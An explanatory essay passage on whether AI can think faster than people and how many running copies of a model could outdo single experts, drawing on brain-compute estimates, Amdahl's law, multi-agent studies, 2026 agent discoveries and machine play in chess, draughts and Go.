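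The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published an objection, which Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but argue that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help to control movements we make without thinking, and that this control accounts for most of the information a person processes. Sauerbrei told the New York Times (Zimmer, 2024) that including the signals we use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Meister accepts that the brain might process far more unconsciously, but told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that nobody had found an example of someone learning or responding much faster this way.

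Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that Zheng and Meister count only the choices people make, not the work of carrying them out. Turning one face of a Rubik's cube is a single choice, but it takes precise control of the fingers, constant correction by touch and sight, and years of practice. Jiang adds that Zheng and Meister's figures come from visible behaviour, so a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the head remains possible.

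The rate also doesn't measure how much thinking goes into a choice. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice takes a second or half an hour. Taking half an hour lowers the rate but probably leads to a better move. A machine that produces a million bits a second isn't necessarily thinking well, or at all, since a home internet connection can transmit data that fast.

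Slow neurons can't explain the limit either. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. They put more weight on our inability to think about several things at once. Even grandmasters consider chess moves one at a time, and a guest at a party can follow only one conversation. This may be a relic of the earliest nervous systems, which steered animals towards food and had to choose one direction at a time. But Meister told Scientific American that the reason is still "a deep mystery".

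If people are slow because they can follow only one line of thought at a time, a machine could overtake them without faster parts by following many lines at once and combining what it learned from them.

### The cost of thinking a thousand times faster

How fast a machine could run a humanlike mind depends on how much computing that mind needs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, tried to estimate this in operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. He assumed that a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

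Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain at every task, given the right software. To think a thousand times faster, a machine would then need

$$10^{15} \times 10^{3} = 10^{18} \text{ operations per second}$$

In 2020 a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI) cost about 10,000 dollars and could perform up to 10^14 operations a second. It would have taken 10,000 of them, for about 100 million dollars. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost around a billion dollars, could have run such a mind 400 times faster than a person thinks.

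The estimate is very uncertain. Fugaku could have run a brain at 40,000 times human speed if the brain needs only 10^13 operations a second, but at only 4 times human speed if it needs 10^17. Carlsmith put the probability that a brain needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent, but if it does, Fugaku would have needed at least 42 minutes to run one second of human thought.

A machine that could run one mind a thousand times faster could, at least in principle, use the same operations to run a thousand copies at ordinary speed. The clock rate would be the same either way, so we cannot infer from it how fast a machine would think.

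### Why memory favours copies over speed

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out memory and the movement of data, which Cannell thinks are the real constraint. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, whereas a GPU has to fetch these numbers from separate memory chips. Cannell estimates that a network the size of a brain would need about 10^15 bits to store them. Moving them all 3 centimetres would take almost 3,000 joules, so doing this 100 times a second would take about 300 kilowatts. The brain moves only the neurons' signals over such distances, which is about a ten-thousandth as much data.

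GPUs reduce the amount of fetching by using each number they fetch for many copies of the network. In Cannell's example, a GPU from 2021 can perform enough operations for a network the size of a brain but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store it. An operator would need about 1,000 GPUs just to store the network, and could then run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed. Cannell argues that buying a million GPUs would only provide more copies, without making any one copy a thousand times faster.

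For example, suppose a chip stores 80 gigabytes of connection strengths and can read 2,000 gigabytes a second. Reading them all takes 40 milliseconds, so the network can run only 25 steps a second, however quickly the chip does arithmetic. But engineers could double the speed by splitting the network between two chips, so that each has half as much to read, provided that the chips could exchange their results quickly enough.

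Cannell's rule is therefore too strict, although it describes a real difficulty. In a later discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Cannell gave a more moderate version, in which memory capacity limits a model's size, while operations and bandwidth (the rate at which data can move) limit its speed.

### Is the brain already as efficient as it can be?

Cannell also argues that brains are slow because slowness saves energy. A circuit uses more energy the more steps it takes each second. Cannell assumes that the brain runs on 10 watts, about half the usual estimate, at up to 1,000 steps a second. An equally efficient circuit would use 10 kilowatts at a million steps a second and 10 megawatts at a billion. At the highest speed, a brain-sized circuit with no special cooling would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

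This argument requires the brain to be close to the best possible efficiency, and Cannell tries to show that it is. The Landauer limit is the minimum heat that a computer must give off to erase a bit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature. Cannell argues that reliable computing takes closer to 1 electronvolt, that sending signals along wires uses more energy, and that each signal crossing a synapse does work similar to multiplying two numbers. From this, Cannell concludes that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the efficiency limit for its size.

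*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes nearly every step of Cannell's argument. A reliable computer may need more energy to represent a bit, but it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Cannell's method implies that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 6,000 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times the physical minimum for a digital circuit, which is below 0.32. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

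Cannell answered that the claim covered only conventional computers, the kind engineers know how to build, and that the methods in the reply would require exotic ones. The critics seem to be right about what physics allows. Cannell may still be right about the next few generations of chips, but an engineering limit on those chips would not rule out later machines that are much more efficient than a brain.

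Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, a machine could think faster by using more power. A reader of Cannell's article pointed out that birds fly a long way for each calorie, but aircraft cross the Atlantic faster because they can burn far more fuel. Heat isn't a decisive obstacle, because a machine can be larger than a brain and use water cooling.

Cannell's own figures suggest that the energy would be affordable. A thousand copies sharing 1,000 GPUs might use about 1 kilowatt each, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 880 dollars for each copy's year of thinking. A single mind running at a thousand times human speed would cost more, because it could not share the data it fetches with other copies. If fetching the data takes 300 kilowatts at human speed, it would take 300 megawatts at a thousand times that speed, as much as 14 Frontier supercomputers use. The electricity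 would cost about 260 million dollars a year, or about 260,000 dollars for each of the thousand years of thinking the mind would do in that time. That price would make more sense for urgent research than for routine work.

### Reading and writing are not thinking

People read non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to Xie and Alanwar. A comfortable speed for a spoken presentation is about 160. Zimmer describes a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers that found an average typing speed of 51 words a minute.

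Language models read and write tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A model's speed depends heavily on its size and the chips it runs on, but 100 tokens a second is an ordinary rate for a commercial service. That is 4,500 words a minute, 28 times as fast as the presenter and 88 times as fast as the average typist.

Models read much faster than they write because they can process a document's tokens in parallel but have to generate new tokens one at a time. A model that processes a 100,000-token document in 10 seconds reads 450,000 words a minute, about 1,900 times as fast as a person.

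However, these speeds measure input and output, not thinking. An actor who delivers a speech in 10 minutes isn't thinking faster than the writer who spent a week on it. Many current models also write pages of working before they answer. If a problem takes 60,000 tokens of working, a model writing 100 tokens a second needs 10 minutes. A person who solves it in 10 minutes with three lines of notes is just as fast.

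Words are also a poor measure of human thought. Xie and Alanwar describe people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who can still do algebra and reason about what others are thinking. Language models also do some computation between one token and the next that doesn't appear in their words. Larger models do more of it, so two models that write at the same speed can do very different amounts of computation each second.

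Counting serial steps gives another comparison. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer must wait for the one below. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second runs through 10,000 layers a second. That is only 50 times a neuron's top firing rate, although the chip's clock rate may be 10 million times that firing rate. A layer and a spike are quite different things, so the number 50 means little in itself, but it does show how much slower a whole model can be than its parts.

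The fairest test of speed is to give a model and a skilled person the same task and measure how long each takes to do it equally well. The result will depend on the task. A model will usually be much faster at summarising a long document, but its speed doesn't help with a problem it gets wrong however long it works.

### Waiting for experiments and people

Even a mind that really did think a thousand times faster would not finish most projects a thousand times sooner, because thinking is only part of the work. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and becomes s times faster while everything else stays the same, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

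$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

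A biologist who spends half their working time waiting for cells to grow would gain little more from thinking a million times faster than from thinking ten times faster. Mathematicians need few experiments, so they could gain far more.

The formula probably understates the gain because it holds waiting time fixed. A fast thinker could plan each experiment more carefully, replace some with calculations, run others at the same time, and design better instruments. These improvements might shorten the biologist's wait considerably, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow its patients for five years.

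Machines can communicate faster with each other than with people. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents, speaking English, each detected that the other was a machine and switched to a faster code of modem-like sounds. People cannot switch to a faster code. Someone who has to approve a plan of 75,000 words needs more than five hours to read it. For a mind that thinks a thousand times faster, that would be like waiting seven months for a reply.

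## Could many fast copies outdo any single person?

Chips that cannot run one mind a thousand times faster may still be able to run a thousand copies of it at ordinary speed. A copy is one running instance of an AI model, with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as every other copy. If engineers built an AI as capable as an ordinary professional but never managed to improve it, they could still run huge numbers of copies, which together might achieve more than a person far cleverer than any one of them.

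### 143,000 years of output

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a developer that has just finished training has enough hardware to run a great many copies.

To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights, which makes 2 operations per weight. During training the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change, and this takes about 4 more. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, while writing one token takes about 2N. The computing that trained the model could instead write

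$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D \text{ tokens}$$

If developers train a model on 15 trillion tokens, the model can generate 45 trillion tokens with the same amount of computing. One copy writing 10 tokens a second would need about 143,000 years to produce that many. If the training took 90 days, the same machines could produce them in another 90 days by running about 580,000 copies at once.

The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but its developer also needed more hardware to train it.

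The rate of 10 tokens a second is a convention. It equals 450 words a minute, nearly three times as fast as a person speaks. At 100 tokens a second, the same computing power would run a tenth as many copies, each ten times faster.

Other assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that chips are as efficient when a model writes as when it is trained, but during writing they often have to wait for weights to arrive from memory. At a quarter of the efficiency, the total would fall from 143,000 years to 36,000. Copies also have to read. An agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools) might read ten tokens for every one it writes. Since reading a token takes about as much computing as writing one, this alone would cut the 143,000 years to 13,000. On the other hand, the formula counts only the first stage of training. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages, which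 often consist of practice on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing as the first, or more. If they doubled the computing used for training, the number of copies would double too.

Even 13,000 years is nearly 300 working lives. The higher figure is comparable to the same DeepMind researchers' standard for ASI, which is the work of 10,000 experts over ten years, or 100,000 years in total. They argue it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level copies, running much faster than humans, amounted to an ASI. They also conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years.

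But a year of output is not a year of useful work. A thousand copies might write the same wrong answer a thousand times.

### What copies gain besides numbers

Copies also have advantages over an equally large group of people. Genewein and colleagues list several that grow as computers improve, including lossless copying and sharing experience.

Engineers can copy an AI's memory exactly, along with its weights. A law firm that adds ten people to a case has to brief each of them, but if an AI has spent a week reading the case files, its operator can start a hundred copies that have all read them, and stop the copies when the work runs out. Training one specialist could therefore be enough to staff a whole profession. The operator can also save the AI's state before a risky step and return to it if the step goes wrong.

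Copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose a thousand copies each practise on different problems. For each copy, the computer works out how the weights should change to improve its answers. It then averages these changes and applies the average to all the copies, so each one benefits from problems it never saw. People can't transfer skill this way. A surgeon who has learned from a thousand operations can describe them to a student, but the student still needs years of practice.

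The weights of most current models stay fixed after release, so copies at work don't learn from one another in this way. They can leave notes for each other, and developers can train the next version on records of the copies' work.

Records can mislead, though. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill, but their notes don't mention how ill the patients looked. An AI that learned from the notes might conclude that the drug kills people. Genewein and colleagues mention the general problem that watching someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. The problem is less serious when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew, as it can when the decision-maker is another copy.

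### The part of the job that nobody can share

Suppose a job would take one person 100 days. For 5 of those days each step depends on the one before, as when someone makes the plan and later fits the results together. Any number of workers can share the other 95. Unlimited copies could reduce the 95 days to almost nothing, but they would still need the 5, so they would finish at most 20 times sooner. This is Amdahl's law again, applied this time to the number of workers:

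| Number of copies | Gain at human speed | Gain if each copy is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 196 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 200 |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 hardly helps. Speed helps much more, because it shortens the 5 days too. Ten copies that are ten times faster do as much thinking per day as a hundred ordinary ones, but finish this job in about a quarter of the time. But on current hardware, adding copies is cheaper than making each one faster.

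The 200-fold gain also requires that all 5 days be spent thinking. If one of them is spent waiting for a laboratory, the fast copies will need at least 1.4 days, and the gain can't exceed 71-fold.

On the other hand, people with more workers often take on bigger jobs. If the 95 days were spent searching one database, researchers with unlimited copies might search a hundred databases instead. The copies could split those 9,500 days of work among themselves, while the planning might still take 5 days. They would finish about 1,900 times as fast as one worker. So copies are most useful for work that can grow without much more planning, such as testing drug candidates or looking for flaws in software.

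### A thousand copies of the same mistake

A crowd's average guess is often better than most of the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. This works only if their errors differ. Copies of one model have the same weights, so they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n copies estimate some quantity, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

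$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges who are each as accurate as one copy. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If each copy's estimate of how long a project will take is typically wrong by 10 days, the average of 1,000 independent estimates will be wrong by about 8 hours. If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will be wrong by about five and a half days.

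The correlation of 0.3 is only an example, and the true figure will vary with the question. Human experts make correlated errors too, since they read the same textbooks. An operator can make the group more varied by giving copies different instructions, documents or tools, or by including models from other developers. According to the table, ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a million with a correlation of 0.3.

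If someone can check answers reliably, only one copy has to be right, so there is no need to average their answers. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, independently of the others. A thousand copies would then have a 63 percent chance of finding it, and five thousand would have more than 99 percent. Wrong attempts waste only computing time, because the checker rejects them. But if the proof needs an idea that the model cannot produce, every copy will fail.

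Genewein and colleagues think human groups outperform individuals mainly by working in parallel and by combining different specialities. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. They say it is an open question whether nearly identical copies can also gain from their differences.

### Keeping everyone informed

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers need training, which takes time from the people already working on it. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand people form 499,500.

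Copies avoid much of the training, since a new one can start with everything an experienced one knows. They also read far faster than people do. If each of a thousand workers wrote a 100-word update every hour, a person would need seven hours to read one hour's updates, while a model that reads 10,000 tokens a second would need about 13 seconds. Genewein and colleagues imagine an AI chief executive who could in effect talk to every employee, which would let a company do without many layers of management.

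Even so, a million copies could not all keep up with one another this way. Each would need 3.7 hours to read one hour's updates, so they would need managers, or summaries that leave things out.

Experiments with present-day agents have found that larger teams are not always better. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had teams of different sizes develop web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, and in larger teams both the total and the amount per agent rose. Token use does not measure the quality of the application, however, so a team of thirty could still be worth the extra tokens if it produced a better one. The best size also depends on how the agents divide the work, so eight is unlikely to be a general limit.

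Kim and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), testing 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation. They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Some agents worked alone. Others worked in teams whose members had no contact, reported to a coordinator, talked among themselves, or combined the last two. More capable models did better under every form of organisation. Teams helped only when their organisation suited the task, and the wrong kind of coordination made results worse.

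The researchers gave every arrangement the same amount of computing, which makes the comparison fair but limits what we can learn from it about copies. It tests whether one agent or several make better use of a fixed amount of computing. A developer with hundreds of thousands of idle copies faces a different decision, because an extra agent costs little and is worth adding even if it helps only slightly. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends asking what one more agent would add and what it would cost, as economists do when they study why firms stop growing.

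### A day in the DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery by a large team of agents. Its scientists had asked Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search worked. For each task, one agent planned and carried out the work and another reviewed it, and agents could create new tasks. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input, using 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. The agents collected about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

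One agent noticed a repeating pattern while reading the DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody knows what the new system does, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active.

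At 10 tokens a second, a single copy would have taken about 250 days to produce 215.6 million tokens. The task was ideal for a large team because agents could examine different stretches of DNA without waiting for each other. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that conventional software finds only the features its programmers specify, and that there is now too much data for experts to look through the results for anything odd. The researchers traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which every copy has. Running hundreds of sessions made it much more likely that one agent would look in the right place, though it did not make any of them more perceptive.

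Biologists dispute how much credit the agents deserve. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says he had described the same system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (Recul, 2026), which draws on CNN's reporting, adds that Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the company implied. Anthropic described its scientists' direction as only "high-level" in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

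Mestre's research is unpublished, so outsiders can't yet compare the two findings. If he is right that they are the same, one doctoral student could find what the agents found. Provided that his data did not help the agents, the search would then show that copies can do a skilled person's work very quickly, but not that they can do what no person could.

People also made some of the most important choices. Yoon and colleagues chose as their test case reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that had already been useful in biotechnology. Recul quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists and called such systems "really good at grunt work" when experts direct them. The search was quick, but by mid-October, more than three weeks after the announcement, nobody knew what the system it found was for.

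### A proof with one mathematician

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted its agents' proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns how numbers break down into factors. People had tried and failed to prove that case.

An ordinary whole number is a product of primes in only one way. In larger number systems this can fail. If we allow the square root of −5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure in each system with an object called the class group. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how these groups vary across number systems. In the family called imaginary quadratic fields, each odd prime corresponds to a certain part of the class group, and they predicted that this part has an average size of exactly 2.

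Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for the prime 3 in 1971. For the next prime, 5, mathematicians could not even show that the average was finite, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). The agents proved in a 191-page paper that the average is 2. A second paper, 70 pages long, proved a related result about the prime 3. The main theorems of both papers passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof.

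The agents belonged to Cogentic, a system that coordinates many copies of an internal version of Gemini 4. Their one human collaborator, the mathematician Carlo Pagano, also used a separate mathematical agent, Aletheia 2. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind credits Cogentic, under Pagano's guidance, with both the original discovery and the later advances.

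It is hard to say how much the guidance mattered. A mathematician who tells a team which of five approaches looks promising may save it months without writing any of the proof. But Cogentic doesn't always need such help. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) describes six papers that Cogentic had produced a week earlier from problem statements, with no mathematician involved.

Mathematics is harder to divide among agents than a database, because later steps of a proof depend on earlier ones. Agents can still try different approaches at once, or prove separate parts for someone to combine. Lean also removes much of the danger from shared mistakes, because it rejects an invalid proof no matter how many agents accept it.

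The proof is strong evidence that a team of agents, with a little help, can outdo any single mathematician on at least one important problem. It is weaker evidence that using many agents helped. To measure that, DeepMind would have to compare the team with one agent given the same problem and the same total computing. Anthropic's search lacks this comparison too. Part of the success must be due to the quality of the underlying model, since a million copies of a much weaker one would presumably have proved nothing.

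### Can many ordinary minds replace one exceptional one?

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won a close game, but the crowd had strong young players to advise it, and 50,000 average players voting without advice would probably not have challenged him. Voting can remove careless mistakes, but it can't produce a move that hardly any of the voters would understand.

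Science gives ordinary minds a better chance, because researchers can build on each other's results for decades. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, so none of the four was indispensable to his discovery. A large enough group of lesser scientists might eventually have made the same discoveries, but these cases don't show that they would have, because all four men were exceptional.

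In Shockley's account of research, a scientist who fails at any one of eight steps publishes nothing. This suggests that a team can do better by giving each step to whoever does it best. A thousand people would include someone good at choosing problems and someone else good at revising papers, but a thousand copies of one model all have the same weakest step. If the model is poor at choosing problems, its copies will work on questions that aren't worth asking, even if they do every other step well. Developers could train some copies to specialize in choosing problems, but they would first need a way to tell which questions are worth asking, and scientists often find that out only years later.

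A crowd of people also varies in ability. The best of a thousand is usually about 3 SD above the mean, while a thousand identical copies are all equally able. But engineers can choose which mind to copy. There was only one von Neumann, whereas a developer that trained a single model of his ability could run hundreds of thousands of copies on the machines that trained it. Those copies would be both numerous and exceptionally able, so their advantage would not depend on quantity making up for lower quality.

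## How far above people have machines already gone?

Machines already beat everyone at some mental tasks, and the size of their lead shows how much room there was above the best people. This lead is easiest to measure in board games, because people and programs follow the same rules and the results are recorded. Computers have also worked out perfect play for a few games and parts of others, so we can compare people with the best that any mind could do.

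### Chess ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
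| 800 | 99% |

The highest human rating in December 2026 is Magnus Carlsen's 2804, his lowest since 2010, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop, is rated about 3650. The 846-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 99.2 percent, which is equivalent to Carlsen drawing about three of 200 games and losing the rest.

Stockfish is rated 846 points above Carlsen. Someone 846 points below Carlsen would be rated 1958, typical of a good club player, so Carlsen has about as much chance against Stockfish as a good club player has against Carlsen. AI Impacts puts the human range in chess at roughly 800 points for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is about 40 percent of that range.

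The figure of 846 is rough because a rating depends on the group of players it comes from. Carlsen earned his 2804 points against people, while Stockfish earned its 3650 against other programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, a forum post by Banks (2026), reports ratings for Stockfish 18 of 4093 on one list for variants of chess and 3829 on another. Even if the true gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were only 600 points, Stockfish would still score 97 percent against him.

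A 2014 handicap match gives more direct evidence. Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish, with help from an older chess program in two and an extra pawn in the other two. Stockfish won each half 1.5 to 0.5, and it has become much stronger since. The Stockfish (2026) announcement of version 19 reports a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18.

It is harder to tell how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Most experts believe a perfectly played game of chess ends in a draw. If they are right, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who never makes a losing mistake. Suppose an engine drew 95 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other five. The perfect player would score 52.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 Elo points. Engines could therefore be close to the top of the Elo scale even if they still make a losing move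 in one game out of twenty.

### Endgames and draughts

Computers can play perfectly near the end of a chess game. Programmers start from every possible checkmate and work backwards move by move, marking the positions from which a player can force one. The resulting tables, called tablebases, now give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

The tables soon revealed mistakes that all the experts had made. Since the mid-nineteenth century, textbooks had taught that a lone knight could draw against two bishops if the defender reached a certain position. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole ending and found that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take up to 66 moves.

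In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat one of Thompson's computers with a queen against its rook. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending for a couple of weeks, tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), by Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, measured such errors in millions of recorded games, using only positions simple enough to appear in the tables. A move counted as an error only if it made the result worse, for example by turning a win into a draw. Amateurs made many errors, and even the best players in the world made a significant number. The difficulty of the position predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. Positions with so few pieces are among the simplest in chess,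 and players study them from books, so human play is probably further from perfect in the middle of a game.

Draughts (checkers) gives a very different result. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so anyone who loses must have made at least one mistake. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Two of those losses were to Chinook, the Alberta team's program, in a 1992 match that Tinsley won by four games to two, with 33 draws.

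A perfect player in Tinsley's place could have avoided only seven losses in 45 years, though Tinsley may also have made mistakes in drawn games that his opponents failed to punish. The best human players had very little room to improve in draughts, but a great deal in chess. One likely reason is that draughts has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, whereas chess has more than 10^40.

### What Go professionals believed

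Go players even out a game by letting the weaker player start with extra stones on the board. Before strong programs existed, professionals liked to guess how many stones they would need against a god who played perfectly, and three or four was a common answer. The Japanese champion Fujisawa Hideyuki was more modest, saying that if the god of Go knew 100 things about the game, he himself knew five or six at most.

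DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. A stronger version then won 60 online games in a row against professionals. In 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie, then the world's top player, a two-stone head start and won in 77 moves. Lee did better with two stones against the Korean program HanDol in 2019, winning one game and losing another.

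These results put the best programs of the time about two stones ahead of the best people. The programs weren't perfect, so people are at least that far from perfect play. The old guess of three or four stones may be right, or too low.

Go professionals were much more wrong about which moves were good. For example, programs often invade a corner early in the game, which teachers used to advise against. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a modern program to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals since 1950. The quality of the moves hardly changed for more than six decades, then rose after AlphaGo appeared. People could still improve once they had a stronger player to learn from, so those decades of level performance did not mark the limit of human ability.

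Go programs still have strange weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a top program. He used a trick that other researchers' software had found, slowly encircling a group of KataGo's stones while making distracting moves elsewhere. KataGo was better than any professional in normal games, but it missed a danger that few human players of any strength would have missed. Much stronger play than the programs' must therefore be possible too.

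### Ideas that grandmasters had missed

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is evidence that machines beat people at chess partly by understanding positions better, not only by examining more of them. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After a few hours of training, it played 100 games against the then-current version of the chess program Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero must have been much better at judging which ones mattered.

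Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to find out whether some of that judgement was new to people. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, and threw out any that also explained the moves in human games or that they couldn't teach to another program through examples. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters.

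Each grandmaster first tried some puzzles unaided, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. Some of AlphaZero's ideas involved giving up material or making a quiet move to gain an advantage much later.

Four players are too few to show how much a grandmaster could gain, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with that style of puzzle. But the players had spent their lives studying the game, with centuries of recorded play and strong engines to help them, and there were apparently still useful ideas that they didn't know. (Whether people could learn everything that a stronger mind knows is a separate question.)

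### Famous problems in mathematics

A chess program only has to win under fixed rules, while a mathematician can use any idea that might help. Mathematics has no Elo scale for comparing machines with people, but in 2026 AI solved several of the best-known problems that generations of able people had tried and failed to solve.

The first was a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. If you draw a given number of points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than a carefully chosen grid. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, 2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

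By July, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. People could easily have understood it decades ago, but nobody thought of it.

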